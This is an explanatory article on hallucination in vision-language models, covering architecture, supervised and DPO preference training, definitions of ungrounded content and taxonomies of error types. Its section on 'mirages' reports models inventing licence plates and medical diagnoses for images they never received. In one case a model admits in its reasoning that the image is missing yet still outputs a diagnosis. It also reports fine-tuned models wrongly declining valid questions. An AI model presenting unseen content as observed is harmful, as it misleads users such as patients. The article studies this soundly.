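# Hallucination in Vision-Language Models: Kinds of Visually Ungrounded Content and Their Use in Preference Training

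## How a vision-language model writes, and how preference training changes it

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept images, and so do many smaller models that anyone can download. VLMs sometimes describe things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a VLM might mention a fridge when the photograph shows only a toaster.

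Preference training is a common way to try to reduce hallucination. Engineers take two answers to the same question about the same image, mark one as better, and adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. In work on hallucination, the worse answer is often a false description that researchers produced for this training.

### From an image to a sentence

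Most open VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connecting module and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a particularly simple one, LLaVA. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers.

The language model cannot use those vectors directly because it works on tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of a fixed length. The connecting module converts the image vectors into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA, this module is a single matrix that turns each patch vector into one of the same length as a token vector. The language model then processes the resulting image tokens alongside the tokens of the question.

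Then the writing starts. The language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image tokens, the question and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the answer and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. Write $m$ for the image, $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before that one. The probability of a whole answer is then a product of the single steps:

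$$\pi(y \mid x, m) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. Each token the model writes, even if it is wrong, becomes part of the input for every later token. The formula does not specify how much the image must influence the output.

### Why the text so far can outweigh the image

A VLM asked for the colour of a banana may answer "yellow" even when the banana in the picture is green. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* to explain the language prior, a model's reliance on patterns in text regardless of what the image shows. They attribute it to an imbalance in training. The language model inside a VLM first learns from text, with far more data and computing than the later training with images uses.

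Researchers can measure the prior by removing the image. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, computed a model's next-token probabilities for the same caption with and without the image, then measured the distance between them. A small distance is often harmless, since a model can complete "Peanut bu" without the image. But in captions that LLaVA wrote for photographs of everyday scenes, the distance shrank as the caption grew, and the number of objects that were not in the image rose. This is a correlation, and it could also arise because captions tend to name large, obvious things first and doubtful ones later.

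*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the decline. For LLaVA-1.5, the successor of LLaVA, the image raised the log-probability of a token by an average of 0.39 in the first half of a caption and 0.07 in the second. This means the image made a token about 1.5 times as probable in the first half and only 1.07 times as probable in the second. The measure describes captions in general much better than it identifies individual false objects. It scored 0.588 at detecting them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

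An experiment on newer models gives more direct evidence because it intervenes instead of observing. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one image, then swapped in a near-identical image with a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own text and let it continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, a large open model, scored 88.8% on the second set of images when it started fresh, but 34.1% after the swap. The score recovered to 85.4% when the request to check again came as a separate message from the user, so the model could use the new image, but its own earlier text had outweighed it.

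Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, found something similar when models had to fill in a single missing word. One item reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and its picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They selected cases in which a model guessed wrong from the text alone and kept that guess after receiving the image. In those cases Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, still answered correctly 92.9% of the time when asked whether the correct thing (here, soccer) was in the picture, but it correctly denied the false alternative (women playing volleyball) only 16.1% of the time. A bias towards "yes" would produce part of this gap, because the right answer was always yes to the first kind of question and always no to the second. But in cases where the image did correct the guess, the same model denied the false alternative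 59.8% of the time, and a uniform bias towards "yes" would not explain that difference.

The correct word is often fairly probable even when the model writes a different one. *Revisit What You See* (2025) compared the probabilities of real and hallucinated objects during captioning. Real objects were more probable on average when the image tokens were present, but removing those tokens reversed the order. If the correct word already has a fair probability, a modest change to the model may be enough to make it the most probable, which is why further training looks promising.

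### Supervised fine-tuning and its gap

The ordinary way to teach a VLM is supervised fine-tuning: give it an image, a question and a model answer, and make that answer more probable. LLaVA went through two stages. The first used 595,000 images with captions and adjusted only the connecting matrix. The second used 158,000 instructions with answers and adjusted the matrix and the language model together. The image encoder stayed fixed throughout. For one example the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

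$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training may change. Only tokens of the answer count. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.3.

This method can increase hallucination as well as reduce it. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's 158,000 answers from captions and lists of object positions. It received no images but was told to write as if it were looking at them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), who introduced LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, acknowledge that the detailed descriptions may contain some hallucinated content. They also found that hallucination dropped significantly when they raised the image resolution, and they concluded that a model learns to state details without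 evidence if many of its training answers mention details too fine for its encoder to pick up.

The loss also has no term for a wrong answer. Raising the probability of "toaster" lowers the total probability of all other tokens, but the loss does not single out "fridge", even if that is the word the model tends to write.

### Preference pairs and the reward objective

A preference pair fills that gap. It consists of a preferred response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a dispreferred response $y_l$ (the "loser") to the same image and question. In text-only work, people usually read two answers from the model and choose one. For images, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) took correct answers as preferred and hallucinated ones as dispreferred in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*.

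To learn from such choices, one assumes that every answer has a reward $r(x, m, y)$, a hidden score for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,m,y_w) - r(x,m,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.88 when the first response's reward is higher by 2.

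Training should then raise the reward without wrecking the model. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,m,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the images and questions in the data and over the answers the model writes to them. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model differs from that copy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the training penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the model can shift towards answers on which the reward score is no longer accurate, or end up repeating a few high-scoring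 ones.

### The DPO loss

Engineers used to pursue this objective in two steps. They fitted a separate reward model to people's choices, then ran reinforcement learning, with the VLM generating fresh answers throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that neither step is necessary. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. The model $\pi^*$ that best satisfies the objective has a known form:

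$$\pi^*(y \mid x,m) = \frac{1}{Z(x,m)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)\, e^{\,r(x,m,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model and boost each answer according to its reward. The factor $Z(x,m)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,m,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,m)} + \beta \log Z(x,m)$$

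The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for both answers because they share an image and a question. It cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,m)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,m)}\right)\right]$$

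The average is now over the preference pairs in a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the formula for text alone. The version with an image follows *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios for a given pair are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that after some training the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the dispreferred answer has one of −3. The preferred answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the dispreferred answer is about a twentieth as probable. The margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$, is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.474.

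These log-ratios are for whole answers, so a large change in the ratio can be a small change in the writing. Over an answer of a hundred tokens, a log-ratio of +2 amounts to making each token about 2% more probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so DPO ensures only that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.474, although the preferred answer would then be *less* probable than before training.

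The gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model, has two parts. One raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and the other lowers that of the dispreferred answer. The same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, scales both. Without the factor $\beta$, the weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 in the example, and it approaches zero once the model separates the pair clearly. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

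When two answers begin with the same words, the upward and downward pushes on the probabilities of those words cancel exactly, because the image, the question and the preceding text are the same. Training therefore acts from the first differing token onwards. Training on a pair with "toaster" in one answer and "fridge" in the other thus targets the error fairly precisely.

### LLaVA-1.5, the usual test model

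Most experiments on preference training against hallucination use LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023. It keeps the design of LLaVA with a few upgrades: a CLIP encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, a small two-layer network in place of the connecting matrix, and the language model Vicuna with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Its training used 558,000 image-caption pairs and 665,000 instruction examples, all public, and took about a day on one machine with eight A100 processors.

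A university group can afford that, which explains much of the model's popularity. Researchers also choose it partly from habit. Zhou and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version because parallel studies had done so. Even in 2026, *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* retrained LLaVA-1.5 as one of two models with public data and a fully reproducible pipeline.

It is far behind the models of late 2026. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the same 960 two-choice questions about images, where guessing scores 50%.

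| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 72.1% |
| People, with the question first and no time limit | 81.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 93.5% |

The smaller LLaVA-1.5 made nearly five times as many errors as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Picking one of two answers is easier than writing a description, so the test is weak evidence of how often either model hallucinates in free text. Still, the gap suggests that findings on LLaVA-1.5 need rechecking before anyone applies them to current systems.

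Image resolution may limit how much preference training can reduce hallucination. When Kang and colleagues cut the image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, from 1,280 to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. LLaVA-1.5 gets 576 image tokens from its 336-pixel input, so some of its false details may arise because the relevant information never reached the language model. Preference training cannot restore that information, so at best it makes those details less probable.

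## What makes a statement visually ungrounded

Visually ungrounded content is a statement about an image that the image does not support. An image rarely settles everything about the scene behind it. A photograph of a closed chest of drawers, for example, fits scenes in which the drawers hold letters and scenes in which they are empty. Write $W(m)$ for the set of realistic scenes that could have produced the image $m$. The image

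- supports a statement that is true in every scene in $W(m)$,
- contradicts a statement that is false in every one of them, and
- leaves open a statement that is true in some and false in others.

A statement is ungrounded if the image contradicts it or does not show whether it is true. Most hard cases depend on how one interprets the word "realistic".

Hallucination is the narrower term for ungrounded content that a model states as if it had seen it. "There are letters in the drawers" is a hallucination, but "The drawers may hold letters" is not, because the wording marks it as a guess.

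### Four ways to lack support

The usual terms come from research on text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. For a caption, the source is the image. The survey's example is also a chest of drawers, and the table extends it to the two remaining cases.

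| Case | Example | Ji and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| The image contradicts the statement | "A mirror stands on top", when the top is bare | Intrinsic |
| The image leaves the statement open | "There are letters in the drawers" | Extrinsic |
| The statement is true but not visible | The same sentence, when the drawers really do hold letters | Extrinsic, though correct |
| There is no image | "The chest is made of oak", after a failed upload | None |

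A statement is most clearly ungrounded when it contradicts the image, and recent models still make such statements often. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models whether an essential part of an object, such as the handlebar of a bicycle or the spout of a kettle, was visible in each of 452 photographs edited to remove it. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered "not visible" for 70.1% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 46.9%. Human annotators scored 97.6%, helped by the researchers re-editing any image that most annotators got wrong. All nine models could recognise these parts when they were present, and did so in at least 94% of the unedited originals.

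*MMPCBench* (2026), a test of whether models object to flawed questions, lists several kinds of information that an image cannot provide: whatever is hidden or outside the frame, invisible physical and chemical properties, and people's states of mind. A question can also prompt an ungrounded statement by assuming there is an answer. Ji and colleagues reprint an example in which a model, asked whom a person in a picture is texting, answered "The driver".

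Even if the drawers do hold letters, the model was right by luck and the statement is still ungrounded. A statement of general knowledge, such as "I. M. Pei designed the Louvre pyramid," is different because it is true whatever the picture shows, so it is not really about the image. Ji and colleagues note that correct outside information can make a text more useful, but they say most researchers treat it with caution because it can't be checked against the source.

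Without an image, nothing narrows the set of possible scenes, and almost any specific description is open.

### Factual errors, misreadings and omissions

A factual error is a false statement about the world, which one can check without the image. Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, or agreement with the source, from factuality, or agreement with the facts. A statement can have either without the other. For example, "The banana is yellow" fits what people know about bananas but contradicts a picture of a green one, while "The poster dates the moon landing to 1968" faithfully describes a poster with the wrong year on it.

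Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, apply this pair of terms to VLMs, but some of their examples don't fit the terms well. They classify mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids and calling a COVID-19 patient's lungs healthy as factuality hallucinations. The models may well have lacked knowledge, but the images contradict both answers, so under the definition used here these are visual errors, whatever caused them.

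The same goes for misreadings, which start from something that is in the picture. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model describing apples as peaches. Ji and colleagues' definition of object hallucination includes this case because it covers "inaccurate" objects as well as non-existent ones. The distinction still matters for the remedy, since a sharper image may help a model that cannot tell an apple from a peach but does little for one that names a fruit from learned associations.

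The answer alone rarely shows whether the model lacked the visual information or had it and failed to use it. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal vectors of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.94 at telling edited images from originals (guessing gives 0.5), while the model's own immediate answer scored 0.82. This suggests that the model had information it did not use. But the classifier may have picked up traces of the editing, so the result is not conclusive.

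An omission is not ungrounded content. If an image shows a toaster and a kettle on a counter, a caption that mentions the toaster but leaves out the kettle contains no false statement. It only has lower coverage, which is the share of the things in an image that a description mentions. A caption that denies the kettle is there is ungrounded, because the image contradicts it. "The counter is otherwise empty" also makes this denial, even though it does not mention a kettle.

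### Hard examples

Suppose a photograph shows a wet street and the model writes "It has rained." Strictly, the wet street doesn't establish this, because a street-cleaning vehicle or a burst pipe could also have caused it. If the roofs are wet too and people are carrying umbrellas, rain is the only realistic explanation, and the image supports the statement. Even with the street alone, "hallucination" seems too strong a word, because the sentence is about the past and a reader will take it as an inference. "Rain is falling" would be a hallucination if no rain is visible, because it reads as a report of something seen.

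The caption "A man is standing by a wall" might accompany a photograph that shows the man only from the waist up. He might be sitting on a high stool, but people normally report posture from sight, so a reader will assume that the picture shows it. If sitting is a realistic possibility, the caption is a mild hallucination. If his head is level with those of people visibly standing next to him, the image supports the caption well enough.

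Naming anything in an image, whether a landmark or a fridge, takes knowledge that the image doesn't contain. "This is the Louvre" is still grounded if the visible features identify the building. If a model adds the architect's name, it is using general knowledge, and a wrong name is a factual error. But if the model writes that a plaque in the picture names the architect when there is no plaque, that is a hallucination.

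The definition concerns only whether the image supports a statement, so a correct answer is grounded even if the model did not use the image to reach it. For example, if a model calls every banana yellow, its answer is grounded when the banana in the picture is yellow.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define a measure of the model's use of the image. It compares the probabilities of the possible answers under the right image with those under another image for the same question, and averages the KL divergence between them. A value of zero means that the image makes no difference. They also prove that ordinary training may do little to discourage this. Compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images. Their losses differ by

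$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text only}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(y; m \mid x),$$

which is the information that the image $m$ carries about the answer $y$ once the question $x$ is known. If 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow and the rest are green, the gap is only about 0.20. With an even split it would be 0.69. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains by looking.

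### Describing an image that was never there

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford reported how vision-language models respond when given no image. *Mirage* defines the mirage effect as an answer that describes non-existent visual input without expressing uncertainty, admitting an assumption or treating the case as hypothetical.

To measure this, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that are not provided, such as "What is the license plate number shown?" It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and birds to circuit diagrams and handwriting. The researchers sent the questions as plain text with no other instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image." to questions that also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the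 missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all at or near the frontier at the time. On average, they produced mirages over 60% of the time. The researchers then added a type of instruction common in evaluations, which told the model that it was a vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. Although this instruction was meant to keep the model's answers close to the image, it raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

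The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave the licence plate as "BYR 3342", from Texas, and the number of people in a crowd as 98. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

When asked to diagnose medical images it had not received, Gemini 3 Pro tended to invent disease. Asadi and colleagues prompted it 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image to describe the picture and give a diagnosis, falsely stating that there was one attachment. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common. The false statement makes these figures a poor guide to how often a model invents a diagnosis in ordinary use, but it resembles a failed upload, where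 the software may report an attachment that never reaches the model. A patient could then get a diagnosis of melanoma from a photograph the model never received, and nothing in the answer would reveal the fault.

Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the companies' own chat applications than through the APIs. Mentioning an attachment in the message raised the rates again.

### Whether a mirage is a hallucination

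Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage is not a hallucination. In their account, a model that hallucinates fills in details "within a valid epistemic frame", meaning that it has an image but gets part of it wrong. In a mirage the frame itself is false, because the model behaves as though it had received an image and builds the rest of the conversation on that. They add that a mirage can contain a correct answer. For example, a model can answer a question about a missing X-ray correctly, with sound medical reasoning.

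They also found that GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when it was told the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when the prompt did not mention the missing image. They take this as a sign of two modes of operation. It may be, but both conditions lacked an image, so the comparison does not show that mirages differ from ordinary hallucinations.

The argument from correct answers is also weaker than it looks. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true as well, like the letters in the drawers, and a mirage always implies the false claim that there is an image and the model has seen it.

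The case for treating a mirage as the limiting case of hallucination starts from $W(m)$. Crop a photograph, blur it or darken it, and the set of scenes that fit it grows. At the end of that process there is a black rectangle, and then no image. At no point does the error change in kind: the model supplies details that the input does not settle. Ahmed and colleagues give a mathematical version. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss determines what the model does with them. Suppose that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually go with such a question:

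$$\pi(y \mid x, \varnothing) = \int \pi(y \mid x, m)\, \hat{p}(m \mid x)\, dm \approx \pi(y \mid x, m^\star)$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the missing image, $\hat{p}(m \mid x)$ is the probability of image $m$ given question $x$ under the training data, and $m^\star$ is the most likely image. In effect, the model answers about $m^\star$. This would also explain the bias towards disease, because medical images tend to enter datasets when they show something noteworthy. However, the averaging is an assumption, and Ahmed and colleagues distinguish mirage from hallucination.

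By the definition at the start of this section, a mirage is a hallucination because it presents unsupported content as observed. Mirages are still worth separating from false details in training, because a false detail can be fixed by correcting the description, but when the image is missing, the right answer is to point that out.

Models can learn to decline questions that come without a valid image. Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on questions paired with the right image, a black image or one of two kinds of wrong image, and taught them to answer only when the image was right. On inputs without a valid image, mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on black images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. In four runs with one model, however, the training also led it to wrongly decline between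 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the right image.

### Tests on newer models

Later models still produce mirages, but the rates depend heavily on the prompt. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) reused the medical prompt, with its false mention of an attachment, on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most versions of the prompt also gave the patient's age, sex and race. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that the models declined in about 82% of 11,700 responses and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of patient and image type, while Gemini did so in at most 3% of responses for any described patient.

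Claude mostly declined, with one exception. When the user was a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Asadi and colleagues' definition of a mirage excludes such responses because they disclose the missing image, but a hospital program that reads only the diagnosis field would still receive an invented diagnosis.

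*SalArt-VQA* (2026) suggests the opposite about GPT-5.4. Its multiple-choice test included an option saying that no image had come with the question. GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose another answer 67.9% of the time. Offering the option presumably makes the missing image easier to notice, so the test may understate how often models invent things without it.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave models black or wrong images instead of no image. They tested an ordinary prompt and one that also asked the model to classify the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank. For three of the 14 models, the table shows the share of invalid images that the model treated as valid, calculated from the published rates.

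| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks about the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The figures in the first column are probably too high. For the ordinary prompt, the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty, so it would count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. Still, the size of the drop suggests that these models can often detect that an image does not fit but seldom report it unless asked.

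When *OneScene-Bench* (2026) withheld the images from questions about scenes, three open models, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, refused none of the questions. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting. The benchmark's counts include only explicit refusals, and a model may guess simply because the prompt demands an answer, which is why Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, interpret admissions of a missing image separately from accuracy. They tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on laboratory science questions without images.

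### Recognising such answers when there is an image

A model might also answer from learned patterns instead of the image, even when the image is present. Readers can't detect this from the answer alone, since it may be correct and mention plausible visual details. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether it can be detected from the model's internal vectors.

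They first needed labelled examples, which they could only get indirectly. They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like". If the model responded to the run without the image by saying that the image was missing, they labelled the response given with the image "non-mirage-like". They discarded the cases in between. The label is imperfect, since a model will answer that a yellow banana is yellow whether or not it uses the image.

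Next they paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings where, with the same image, one produced a mirage-like response and the other did not. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal vectors, on these pairs. Linear probes on the residual stream of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the benchmark, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that saw only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probe's smallest lead over this text classifier was just over one percentage point.

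Another probe did much better, reaching up to 97%. It used the difference between the vectors from the runs with and without the image. Part of this success is unsurprising because the researchers derived the labels from those same two runs. Anyone who has already run the model twice can also compare the answers directly.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions with little helpful text. GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions behind mirage-like responses were impossible for a person to answer without the picture, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis because they did not alter the model's internal vectors to see whether its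 answers would change.

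## Kinds of ungrounded content: objects, attributes, relations, scenes and reasoning

Researchers classify ungrounded content by what it gets wrong about an image. A sentence may mention an object that is absent, describe a visible object incorrectly, or state a wrong conclusion from correct details.

In an example photograph of a shop, a white toaster with a $30 price tag stands on a shelf, with a steel kettle tagged $20 to its right. A woman is looking at the kettle, and a sign above the shelf reads "SALE".

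| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The thing is not there | "There is a microwave on the shelf" |
| Attribute | The thing is there, but it has a different colour, number, state or position | "The toaster is red" |
| Relation | The things are there, but their arrangement or interaction is different | "The woman is holding the kettle" |
| Scene or event | The setting, or what is going on in it, is different | "A cooking class is under way" |
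| Text | Writing in the image has other letters or figures | "The sign reads SALT" |
| Reasoning | The details are right, but the conclusion does not follow | "The toaster costs $30 and the kettle $20, so together they cost $60" |

The photograph contradicts all six examples, but statements that it neither confirms nor contradicts fall into the same kinds. For example, "The kettle is full" is about an attribute.

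Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Hal-Eval*, count wrong names as object errors, along with pure inventions.

### How the main schemes divide the errors

Research on hallucination in VLMs has dealt mostly with objects. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) traces this focus to earlier research on image captioning, which compared the objects in a caption with those in the picture. A common scheme now divides hallucinations into objects, attributes and relations. Chen and colleagues point out that this scheme has no category for a wrong scene. Jiang and colleagues add a fourth kind, the event, which is an invented object with a story around it. Their example is a kangaroo that "is hopping near the zebras, seemingly foraging".

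Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, add scenes instead. HalLoc is a dataset of about 156,000 texts with labels on single tokens, so it needs rules on which words count as hallucinated:

- For an absent object, only the word for the object counts.
- For a wrong attribute, both the property and the object count, as in "white shelf".
- For a wrong relation, both objects and the words that link them count, as in "mirror above the sink".
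- For a wrong scene, only the scene word counts, such as "sunny" or "office".

Under these rules, "mirror" and "sink" count as hallucinated even though both are in the picture. A relation error therefore adds at least three words to the count, while an absent object may add only one, so counting hallucinated words gives relations more weight than counting errors does.

Chen and colleagues sort ungrounded content into three levels. The object level covers what things are, how many there are and where they are. The attribute level covers finer details such as colour, shape and posture. The scene level covers relations, events and the setting as a whole.

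*MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models find hallucinated phrases, has the most detailed scheme, with twelve types. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same types to train models that find and label such phrases. Six are perception errors: a wrong object, misread text, and a wrong number, colour, shape or position of a single thing. The other six are reasoning errors: wrong numerical or spatial relations, faulty logic, faulty calculation, wrong outside knowledge and misunderstanding the question. None of the twelve covers a wrong scene, and when Jin and colleagues tested their models on HalLoc, they matched the types only to its objects, attributes and relations.

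A fifth scheme borrows its headings from computer vision. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, define ten subtypes under four visual tasks:

- Detection covers invented objects, wrong counts and whole objects inferred from a visible part.
- Segmentation covers misread text and wrong shapes.
- Localisation covers wrong positions, both in the picture and relative to other things.
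- Classification covers wrong colours, actions and interactions.

The table shows where each scheme puts eight errors. A dash means that the published definitions do not name the error.

| Error | Jiang and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | Object | Object | Object | Object | Detection |
| Wrong colour | Attribute | Attribute | Attribute | Colour attribute | Classification |
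| Wrong count | – | – | Object | Numerical attribute | Detection |
| Wrong place in the picture | Attribute | Attribute | Object | Spatial attribute | Localisation |
| Wrong place relative to another thing | Relation | Relation | Scene | Spatial relation | Localisation |
| Wrong weather or setting | – | Scene | Scene | – | – |
| Misread text | – | – | – | Text (OCR) | Segmentation |
| Wrong sum | – | – | – | Calculation | – |

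Wang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of realistic errors are hard to place in their scheme of ten subtypes. One subtype also includes statements that may be well grounded. Their example is a model that infers a complete car from a visible piece of tyre, but a car may be the only realistic explanation.

Their headings are meant to identify the visual skill that a model lacks, but their own results suggest that "segmentation" does not describe a single weakness. They tested a model with each of six image encoders and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to a false caption than to the true one. With SAM, an encoder trained to find the exact outlines of objects, the model made this mistake for 1.9% of the captions with a wrong shape and 16.2% of those with misread text, the worst text result of the six. Skill with outlines evidently does not carry over to reading.

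### One sentence under several schemes

Jin and colleagues include a worked example in the prompt they give their models: "The bright red sports car is parked near a lake." Suppose the photograph shows a blue hatchback in a car park, with no water in sight. The first row below gives their tags, and the other rows apply the published definitions.

| Scheme | "bright red" | "sports" | "parked near a lake" |
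|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve types, as Jin and colleagues tag them | Colour attribute | Object | Spatial attribute |
| HalLoc's four types | Not counted | Object | Object ("lake" only) |
| Chen and colleagues' levels | Not counted | Object level | Object level |

The lower two rows assume that "sports car" is an object error because it is the wrong name for a hatchback. Both schemes then leave out the wrong colour, because they count attribute errors only for correctly identified objects. But one could equally treat "car" as correct and "sports" as a wrong attribute. Both schemes would then count two attribute errors and one absent lake, raising the total for the same sentence and photograph from two to three.

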